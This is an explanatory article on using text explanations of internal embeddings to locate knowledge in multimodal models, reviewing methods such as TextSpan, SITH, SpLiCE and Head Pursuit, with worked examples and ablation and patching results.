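# Using text explanations of internal embeddings to locate knowledge in multimodal models

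## Multimodal models, their internal embeddings and what it means to locate knowledge

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Between input and output, the network computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read. An internal embedding is the vector that the network computes for one input position (a patch of an image, or a piece of a word) at one layer. Papers also call it a hidden state or an activation. A text explanation is a word, phrase or sentence that a researcher or a program attaches to an internal embedding to describe what it represents. Text explanations can also describe a component, which is a part of the network that writes to the embeddings.

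Researchers use text explanations of a model's internal embeddings to look for where the model holds a concept or a fact. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) gave this line of work its name by creating the category "Text-Explanations of Internal Embeddings". What researchers can find this way depends on the model's design and on what "holds" means.

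### Three types of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of N images and their N texts, where N was 32,768. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

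cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

CLIP can classify pictures into categories it wasn't trained on. A user encodes "a clock tower", "a lighthouse" and any other candidate labels, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The same comparison gives researchers an easy way to describe a vector in words, which is probably why so much of the early work on text explanations used CLIP. But training matches only the final vectors of the two encoders, so the comparison may not work for a vector from the middle of the image encoder.

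A vision-language model (VLM) receives an image and text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM that many interpretability papers study. The original LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna with a single projection matrix, which turns each vector from the encoder into one with as many dimensions as Vicuna's word embeddings. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-text pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers.

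A VLM can work without that second stage. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) connected each of three image encoders to each of three language models and trained only the projector, a small network between them. An automatic judge gave the resulting captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished VLM. The three language models had learned only from text, so whatever their weights hold about towers and architects came from text.

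Text-to-image diffusion models work in the other direction. Lin and colleagues explain that the network is trained to predict noise that has been added to images. To make a picture, it starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. A text encoder, which in some models is CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers link the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Knowledge of what a clock tower looks like could therefore be in the text encoder, the denoising network or both.

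### One picture on its way through a VLM

A multimodal model might receive a photograph of a clock tower and the question "Who designed this tower?" The image encoder cuts the photograph into square patches. One of the encoders that Krojer and colleagues used takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a matrix to get a first embedding. Its layers then exchange information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the clock face also reflects the tower around it. The projector converts the 576 vectors to the format of word embeddings, and the model places them in one sequence with the embeddings of the question. A visual token is the embedding of one image patch at any point in this process, whether in the encoder or in the language model.

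Inside the language model, every position has a residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum: it starts as the token's first embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds a result. A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information, since each head reads from the streams at other positions and writes into the stream at this one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time and consists of many small units called neurons. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the sum for one layer is:

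embedding after the layer = embedding before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can work out what each head or MLP added to it. But Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so finding information at one layer doesn't show that it originated there. If a method reads "clock" from the embedding at layer 20, an earlier layer may have added that information, or it may have come from the image encoder with the visual token.

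After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the embedding at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a high-scoring token as the first piece of the architect's name, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next piece.

In most current VLMs, the image comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore carry only information available from the image, whatever the user asks. The patch on the clock face has the same embedding for "Who designed this tower?" as for "What time is it?", and attention heads at later positions have to retrieve what the question requires.

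### Concepts and facts

The example involves two kinds of knowledge, concepts and facts. A concept is general, such as what a clock looks like or what makes a surface look like stone. A fact is about a particular thing. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) represents facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as ("France", capital, "Paris"). For the photograph, the triplet would be (this tower, designed by, the architect).

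To name the architect of a clock tower in a photograph, a model has to identify the tower from the image and then supply the name from its weights, because the pixels do not show it. A person can look at the photograph to check whether the explanation "clock" fits a given patch, but cannot check the architect's name this way. Explaining a visual token as "clock" also gives no evidence about where the model stores the name.

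### Readable, used and stored

Saying that knowledge is "at" some place in a network can mean three things. Information is readable at a place if some method can decode it from the embeddings there. It is used at a place if the model relies on it there to produce its output. It is stored at a place if the weights there hold it.

Text explanations can show that information is readable from embeddings. So can probes, an older method in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as colour, from embeddings. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing something inside it.

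Ablation removes or neutralises an embedding or a part of the network, for example by overwriting it with zeros or its average over a dataset. If the output gets worse, the model relied on that part for something.

Activation patching copies an embedding from one run of the model into another run on a different input. If the second run's output changes to match the first run's, the embedding carries information that differs between the two inputs.

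Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference between ablating and patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Ablating an embedding could disturb how the model handles English, sentences about places or the Colosseum. Patching between the two prompts keeps the language and type of sentence constant, which isolates the effect of the landmark. A researcher could likewise patch between photographs of two clock towers and check whether the model then names the second tower's architect.

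The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an embedding from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two results can differ. Some networks contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation made the original head look much less important than it was.

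The clock tower example shows how each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose a probe can decode from the visual tokens that the clock's hands are gold. The colour does not help the model name the architect, and erasing it might leave the answer unchanged. The weights do not store the colour either, because the network computed it from this photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, calls information "leftover" if earlier processing left it in an embedding and later layers never access it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct test of whether a language model uses a property, which is to remove the property from the embedding and measure how the model's performance changes.

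There seems to be a large gap between the information that can be read from a VLM's internal embeddings and the information the model uses. Veikherman and colleagues asked two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its visual tokens still contained evidence for the right answer. They estimate that the tokens did in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The bounds depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves when someone highlights or obscures the object, but an intervention supports the general finding. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had found none.

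Facts can also be readable from a model's embeddings without appearing in its output. Gekhman and colleagues asked three text-only language models roughly 1,700 factual questions and trained a classifier on the models' embeddings to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did, by a relative margin that averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

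A model can use information that a given method fails to read. A lens, a method that scores an embedding against a set of words or texts, might return only meaningless word fragments for a patch on the tower's spire. If the model names the wrong architect after a researcher ablates that patch, it was relying on something there. That information came from the picture, so the weights at that point need not store anything about the spire. The lens may have missed the information. Krojer and colleagues found that two common lenses missed much of what their own method could describe in the same visual tokens.

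Finally, the weights of an MLP may store the link between this tower and its architect even when the model fails to recognise the tower in a photograph taken at night. During that run, nobody can read the architect's name from any embedding, and the model does not use it. The model may still answer correctly when a typed question names the tower.

Evidence of where a model uses a fact is also a poor guide to where it stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to 652 facts in GPT-J, a text-only language model. The results did not predict which layer to edit to change a fact. Edits to early and middle MLP layers often worked even when tracing had identified other layers. A successful edit does not show where the old fact was stored either, because a researcher may be able to write a new fact into weights that never held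 the old one.

### The survey's category and its reservation

In their survey, Lin and colleagues list four papers under text explanations of internal embeddings. Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan, which assigns descriptions to CLIP's attention heads, and Balasubramanian and colleagues added a scoring function that ranks descriptions across components. Bhalla and colleagues developed SpLiCE, which rewrites a CLIP embedding as a combination of a few named concepts. Parekh and colleagues learned from a VLM a dictionary of concepts, each with a visual and a verbal side. Lin and colleagues write that all four papers "aim to interpret where knowledge is stored in the model", and their appendix labels each "Knowledge Localization".

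Text explanations of embeddings can't support that claim by themselves. A match between a text and a head's output shows what information can be read from the output, but not whether the model uses it. The survey describes a test of use in which ablating CLIP heads that encode water reduces the model's reliance on the background when it classifies water birds. This still doesn't establish that the heads store the knowledge, because they may pass on what earlier layers computed.

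Lin and colleagues have a different reservation, which is that the methods dealt mainly with simple concepts such as colour and location, and nobody knew whether they would work for abstract ones such as physical laws. They also found little work on models other than CLIP, particularly those that generate images or video. By their own listing, three of the four papers studied CLIP, and the fourth studied a VLM built from CLIP and the language model OPT. Research was already starting to cover other models, however, as the title of the paper by Balasubramanian and colleagues ends with "beyond CLIP".

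Since then, Krojer and colleagues have matched visual tokens in 15 VLMs to words in whole sentences, so that a patch can be described as "stone tower with gold clocks". Other researchers have trained language models to describe internal embeddings or answer questions about them. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) studies unified models, which both answer questions and generate images, and turns their embeddings into pictures. Lin and colleagues had left unified models out of their survey because they knew of no studies of how these models work inside.

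## Attaching words to attention heads and neurons

TextSpan, the earliest of the four methods in Lin and colleagues' category, describes an attention head with the texts that best account for how its output varies across images. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt developed it in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) for CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which passes image patches through layers of attention heads and MLPs. Later papers adapted the idea to vision models trained without text, to single neurons and to the language models inside VLMs.

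### CLIP's output as a sum

The image encoder has one position for each patch and one extra, the class token. The class token starts from the same learned vector for every picture and collects information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, the encoder multiplies the class token's embedding by a projection matrix P to get the image vector that CLIP compares with texts.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, the image vector is one too:

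image vector = P · (starting vector) + sum over layers of P · (attention output) + sum over layers of P · (MLP output)

Gandelsman and colleagues divide the attention outputs further, by head and by position. The contribution that head h in layer l takes from position i is

c(i, l, h) = P · α · W · z

where z is the embedding at position i before the layer, α is the attention weight (how strongly the class token draws on that position) and W is a matrix of weights that belongs to the head. Adding these vectors up over all positions gives the contribution of one head. Adding them up over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch. The encoder also rescales its embeddings along the way, and the researchers fold this rescaling into the terms.

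P has already converted every term to the same number of dimensions as a text vector. The dot product of a text vector with the whole sum equals the sum of its dot products with the terms. If a photograph gets a high score for "a clock tower", a researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much of the score came from a given head, or from the patch on the clock face. It is less certain that a single term means the same as the text closest to it, because CLIP's training matched only the totals with texts.

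Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, which replaces a contribution with its average, to find out which terms matter. They measured how well CLIP then classified pictures from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs together lowered the accuracy of ViT-L, a CLIP model with 24 layers of 16 heads, from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically.

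The last four attention layers therefore directly contribute most of the information in the image vector. The experiment measures only direct contributions, so anything a late head copies from earlier layers counts as that head's contribution.

### How TextSpan chooses descriptions

TextSpan needs a head's outputs for many pictures and a pool of candidate texts. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 sentences, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of images and then for more examples of certain kinds, such as colours and letters. The algorithm works as follows:

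1. Calculate the dot product of every text vector with the head's output for every picture.
2. Choose the text whose dot products vary most across the pictures.
3. Subtract the part that lies in this text's direction from all the head outputs and all the other text vectors.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head produces outputs with only two dimensions. For three photographs, its outputs are (3, 1), (0, −2) and (−3, 1). The candidate words are "red", "crimson" and "round".

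| Word | Vector | Dot products, round 1 | Variance | Vector after removing "red" | Dot products, round 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 3, 0, −3 | 6 | – | – | – |
| crimson | (0.8, 0.6) | 3, −1.2, −1.8 | 4.56 | (0, 0.6) | 0.6, −1.2, 0.6 | 0.72 |
| round | (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 2 |

The algorithm first picks "red", which explains 6 of the 8 units of variance in the outputs. Removing that direction leaves the outputs (0, 1), (0, −2) and (0, 1). "Crimson" ranked second in the first round, but most of the variance it could explain was removed along with "red", so the algorithm picks "round" next. The descriptions also depend heavily on the pool. Without "red" in the pool, the first description of the same head would be "crimson".

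Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. For some heads, the top descriptions have an obvious theme:

| Layer, head | Two of the top five descriptions | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" | Colours |
| 21, 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Geolocation |
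| 22, 2 | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" | Locations |
| 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Counting |
| 22, 1 | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" | Shapes |
| 22, 8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" | Letters |

Other heads have no clear role. The top description for head 3 in layer 21, "Precise timekeeping mechanism", fits the clock tower, but the next four are about Canadian lakes, Andorra, a sports challenge and the Namib Desert. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with others.

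To check the descriptions, the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that lay along its 60 chosen texts and mean-ablated everything else. ViT-L still classified 72.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This provides only limited support for the descriptions, because almost any 60 texts would cover most of a head's output. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's weight matrix in ViT-L as 64, so the head's outputs vary in only about 64 independent directions. Smaller sets of texts are more informative, and with those too, ChatGPT's sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did.

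### What the Waterbirds and segmentation tests support

The Waterbirds dataset shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP tends to mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds, and waterbirds on land for landbirds. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to be about location, and mean-ablated them. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives accuracy for the worst of the four bird-background combinations.

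| CLIP model | Intact | Best random ablation | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, the labelled heads beat the best random set by 15 points, which is good evidence that as a group they carry information about the background. The margin is only 5 to 6 points in the other two models. The label also fits a side effect in ViT-H, where accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, as one would expect if the water had been helping the model. But the test covers only the location label. For colour, counting, shape and the other labels, the evidence is that pictures with a high score for a description tend to match it.

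Adding up the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a heatmap showing which parts of a picture provide evidence for a text. Gandelsman and colleagues compared their heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The heatmaps classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. On a stricter measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions, the heatmaps scored 54.5% and the earlier method 47.5%. These results support the division by patch and do not depend on the heads' labels.

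The two divisions can also be combined. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description in one geolocation head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches on the tower contributed to it. So, at least for this picture, the head's output shows the link between the landmark and its city, but the heatmap does not show where the model stores that link.

### Better labels for heads

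TextSpan produces a list of texts for each head, and a person has to decide what they have in common. Yeo, Mao and colleagues argue in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) that this is laborious and often inconclusive. Their method finds heads without using descriptions. Using pictures of birds against conflicting backgrounds, it compares the heads that matter most when CLIP answers wrongly with those that matter most when it answers correctly. The heads that stand out in the wrong answers probably carry information about the background, and the researchers examine what they represent only afterwards, as a check. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) keeps TextSpan but adds a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's descriptions fit a single concept.

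Gentile and colleagues also criticise TextSpan because its descriptions depend on the pictures used and because one list has to cover a whole head. Their method, SITH, needs no pictures. It applies singular value decomposition to a head's weight matrix, which splits the matrix into pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes the other in response. SITH then expresses each direction as a combination of a few texts, after correcting for the modality gap (the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of CLIP's space).

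For head 7 in layer 22 of ViT-L, SITH's texts for the leading direction include "late december", "winterwear" and "winter buds". TextSpan's descriptions of the same head are also about seasons, among them "Serene winter wonderland" and "Crisp autumn leaves". This agreement is encouraging because TextSpan used the head's outputs on photographs, while SITH used only its weights. However, SITH is designed to favour texts that resemble those it has already chosen, which makes its explanations easier to read but could also make a mixed direction seem uniform.

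Labels for weights come closer than labels for embeddings to describing what a network stores. But W stores a rule for turning the head's input into its output, so the head can write "winter" to the class token only if the residual stream already contains a sign of winter.

### Vision transformers trained without text

Most vision models have no text encoder, so researchers cannot compare their components with text directly. To allow this comparison, *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) converts each component's contribution into CLIP's space.

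Their program first traces the network's calculation backwards from the output. It splits the result into a sum wherever an operation is linear and stops when it reaches one that isn't. This yields contributions c₁ to c_N that add up to the model's own image vector. The researchers then train a linear map f for each component so that the converted contributions add up to the vector that CLIP computes for the same picture:

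f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_N(c_N) ≈ CLIP's image vector

Unrestricted maps could distort what a component does, for instance by magnifying a faint trace of colour in a component that mainly responds to shape. To prevent this, the maps should preserve which features are strong and which are weak, both within a component and between components. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that only orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), scaled by a common factor, can do so. Their training loss therefore includes a penalty for departing from orthogonality:

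loss = average of [1 − cos(sum of converted contributions, CLIP's vector)] + λ · sum of ‖fᵀf − I‖

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The training uses ImageNet pictures but not their category labels.

The researchers could check the conversion on DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures, because its final layer contains a vector for every category. They used TextSpan to describe each component with ten category names, once with DeiT's own vectors and once after conversion to CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty, 8% with a single map for all components, and about 1% for ten names picked at random from the 1,000 categories. The conversion preserves a good deal, but about four in five names changed. Some of these were near matches, but individual labels in converted models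 are still hard to trust.

Balasubramanian and colleagues mainly rank components rather than label them. To score components for a feature such as pattern, they take example texts like "spotted pattern" and "striped pattern" and project both a component's converted contribution and the whole converted image vector onto the space these texts span. The score is the correlation between the two projections across images.

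The rankings showed that many components share one feature, which seems to be due to redundancy. When the researchers ablated layers one after another, starting from the last, the accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2, a model trained on a different and larger collection of pictures, quickly fell to zero. Four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT) reached zero only after losing more than half their layers, apparently because they encode the same useful features several times. In Swin and MaxViT, components often don't respond strongly to any feature individually but encode one well together, so "location" can't be assigned to a single component in these models.

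One experiment shows that the specialisation is not an artefact of the conversion. The researchers chose components by their scores but searched for similar pictures using the model's own vectors. For a leopard-print handbag, the components for pattern retrieved leopards, while those for fabric retrieved bags made of similar glossy material.

They also repeated the Waterbirds test, ablating in each model the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. The gains were smaller in DeiT (73.3% to 81.5%), Swin (83.4% to 87.1%), MaxViT (77.7% to 81.4%) and DINOv2 (96.7% to 97.8%). These figures compare each model only with its intact version. Random ablation produced gains of up to 10 points in the earlier CLIP experiment, so some of the smaller improvements may have little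 to do with the choice of components.

### Neurons in CLIP

CLIP's MLPs contribute little to the output directly, so TextSpan leaves out their neurons. Ablating a neuron is not very revealing either, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured a different route, on which a neuron writes to the residual stream, later attention heads pick up what it wrote, and they pass it to the output. For one picture, the second-order effect of a neuron is

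sum over later layers, heads and positions of (a · α) · (P · W · w)

where a is the neuron's activation at a position, α is the attention weight from the class token to that position, and w is the fixed vector that the neuron writes when it is active. The first bracket depends on the picture and the second only on the weights.

In ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, mean-ablating these effects lowered accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. Ablating them in layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. When the researchers instead overwrote the activations and let the change pass through the rest of the network, accuracy was 52.3%, which they attribute to later components compensating. A single neuron's effect was significant in fewer than 2% of pictures, and a single direction, scaled for each picture, could replace it with a negligible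 loss of accuracy.

That direction lies in CLIP's shared space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could express it as a weighted sum of texts. With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed effects preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy. But 128 texts are too many to serve as a label, and even those with the largest weights are often unrelated. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top words from a list of common English words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

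The researchers tested the text descriptions by using them to create pictures that CLIP might misclassify. If a neuron links deer with some unrelated object, CLIP might classify a picture of a dog next to that object as "deer". A language model wrote scenes containing such objects, and an image generator drew them. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 out of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the objects came from random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, it misclassified between 5 and 8 pictures in 100, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons. Most attempts failed, but the descriptions predicted mistakes on new pictures, which is a more direct test of the words than ablating a whole layer.

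Polysemantic neurons make it hard to locate a concept. Ablating neuron 2914, for example, would affect how the model processes both yachts and convertibles. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examined a smaller unit, a pair of one neuron and one attention head, and found that some pairs were still polysemantic. Heads can also have several functions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head shows that it is important but not what it does.

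### Neurons that turn image content into words

CLIP's two encoders were trained together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a model that combined BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single projection matrix connecting the two was trained on captioned pictures while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

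Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the projection already turns pictures into words. They matched its outputs for 1,000 pictures to the nearest tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary and used CLIP to measure how well those tokens fitted the pictures. The average score was 19.2, the same as for random vectors, while nouns that people had used to describe the pictures scored 27.9. They concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J. But Krojer and colleagues later found that common lenses miss much of the content of visual tokens, so a safer conclusion is that nearest-token matching, the lens used here, could not decode the projection's outputs.

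To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun in each of the model's captions. They scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the noun's score changes with that activation, and examined the top 100 neurons for each picture. A neuron in an MLP always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, and multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Only half of the top neurons produced mostly English words, and the researchers limited their analysis to those. The CLIP score for the match between the words and the pictures was 23.4, compared with 21.7 for shuffled pairs and 23.6 for the model's full captions.

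Ablating the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. GPT-J has about 459,000 such neurons, so the experiment identified a small share that matters a great deal for a given word. It is less useful as a test of the labels, because the researchers selected the neurons for their influence on that noun, whatever their descriptions were, and so could expect its probability to fall. It also doesn't show what any single neuron does. The neurons' activations are better evidence that they respond to particular things, because they outlined the objects in pictures from 12 categories more accurately than the activations of random neurons did.

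This study comes closer than the work on CLIP to showing where knowledge is stored. The vector that neuron 2019 writes is part of GPT-J's weights, which were learned from text alone, so the neuron was linked to words about horses before the model received any picture. However, a link to a concept doesn't show that the neuron stores a fact about a particular horse. Recognising horses in photographs also depends on the encoder and the projection.

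### Labelling and editing heads in generative models

A generative VLM has no text encoder that matches its internal embeddings, but its unembedding matrix contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors as candidate descriptions for attention heads. Like TextSpan, its algorithm chooses one candidate at a time. At each step, it picks the token whose vector has the largest sum of absolute dot products with the head's outputs across all examples. It then recalculates the best weights for all the tokens chosen so far, subtracts the weighted sum of their vectors from the outputs and repeats. Basile and colleagues note that the logit lens, which multiplies a single embedding by the unembedding matrix, amounts to one step of this procedure on one example.

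In Mistral-7B, a text-only language model, the top tokens for head 14 in layer 25 are "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The most common logit lens results for this head also include months, but mixed with "Sunday" and "breakfast".

Researchers can also use the method to find the heads associated with a chosen concept. They restrict the candidates to words for that concept, such as colour words, and rank all heads by the share of variance those words explain. Basile and colleagues did this in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, using the heads' outputs for image patches. They then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1 to suppress the concept or by 5 to promote it. The table shows how often words for the concept appeared in captions, where 1 is the rate in the unedited model.

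| Edit | Colours | Sentiments | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads × −1, chosen by Head Pursuit | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 heads × −1, chosen by logit lens | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 16 heads × −1, random | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| 32 heads × 5, chosen by Head Pursuit | 2.44 | 4.57 | 1.61 |

The captions remained usable, keeping 83% to 98% of their original quality scores after the suppression and close to 90% after the promotion. In one case, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink".

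Classification gave similar results. Reversing the 32 heads most associated with digit names cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original level, while reversing random heads left it at 99%. Reversing heads chosen for digits also affected the recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Textures were an exception, as reversing 16 heads left accuracy at 94% of its original level. Reversing random heads did more damage in some other models. In Gemma3-12B, reversing 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of its original level.

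These controls are stronger than those in the earlier papers because they compared the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers and with heads that a rival method selected for the same concept. They support the labels for colour, sentiment and quantity well, at least for groups of heads. But multiplying a head's output by −1 reverses it rather than removing it, which is twice as large a change as ablation to zero. The experiments therefore show that these heads can control colour words, but are weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. They also measured only the model's written output, so the model may still have represented the sweater as pink after it stopped mentioning the colour.

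The choice of keywords also matters. In Gemma3, sentiment words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens led the algorithm to select heads for individual letters. Basile and colleagues therefore had to limit the list to single-token words.

Describing a head by what it writes also leaves out where it gets its information. *Gaze Heads* (2026) identified heads in VLMs by the part of the picture they attend to while the model describes it. These heads make up fewer than 9% of the total. Redirecting their attention to another part of the picture made the model answer about that part in 83.1% of cases, where chance was 16.7%. Making the same change to randomly chosen other heads had no such effect. A head like this might carry a colour for one question and a shape for another, and then no fixed list of words would describe it well.

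## Splitting an embedding into a few named concepts

A label for an attention head summarises what the head does across many pictures. Other methods explain one embedding at a time by rewriting it as a short list of weighted concepts, such as "clock" 0.6, "tower" 0.3 and "stone" 0.2. SpLiCE takes its concepts from a fixed vocabulary. CoX-LMM and sparse autoencoders first learn a set of directions from the model's own embeddings, which a person or another program must then name.

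### SpLiCE and its fixed vocabulary

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrote CLIP's image vectors as weighted sums of word vectors. They drew their vocabulary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of captioned images. They removed near-duplicates so that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a vector.

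Because of the modality gap, a sum of word vectors with positive weights can't get close to an image vector. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescales the results to length 1. This centring seems to remove little of a picture's content. When Bhalla and colleagues described the average image vector in words, they got terms for photographs in general, such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics".

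Let z be the centred image vector, C the matrix with the centred word vectors as its columns, and w the list of weights. SpLiCE solves this problem for each picture:

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ · (sum of the weights), with no weight below 0

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also doesn't place opposites in opposite directions, since a term and the same term preceded by "not" have an average cosine similarity of 0.87.

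Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and their vectors are at right angles to each other. Each word's weight is then the dot product of its vector and the image vector, minus λ, or zero if the result is negative.

| Concept | Dot product with z | Weight if λ = 0.1 | Weight if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| tower | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| stone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| beach | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
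| *Cosine similarity of the weighted sum to z* | | *0.86* | *0.78* |

A stronger penalty shortens the list from three concepts to two but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Even without a penalty, the similarity cannot exceed 0.86, mainly because part of this image vector lies in directions that none of the four words covers. In the real vocabulary the word vectors overlap, so "clock" and "clock tower" can account for the same part of the embedding, and the weight of one depends on whether the other is available. Bhalla and colleagues usually set λ between 0.2 and 0.3, which gave 5 to 20 concepts.

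The SpLiCE paper tested its concept lists by turning them back into vectors and using these to classify images in place of CLIP's own vectors. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 but fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. With 512 concepts, SpLiCE matched CLIP on all three datasets tested with that many, but CLIP's vectors have only 512 dimensions, so a list that long is no simpler than the original vector.

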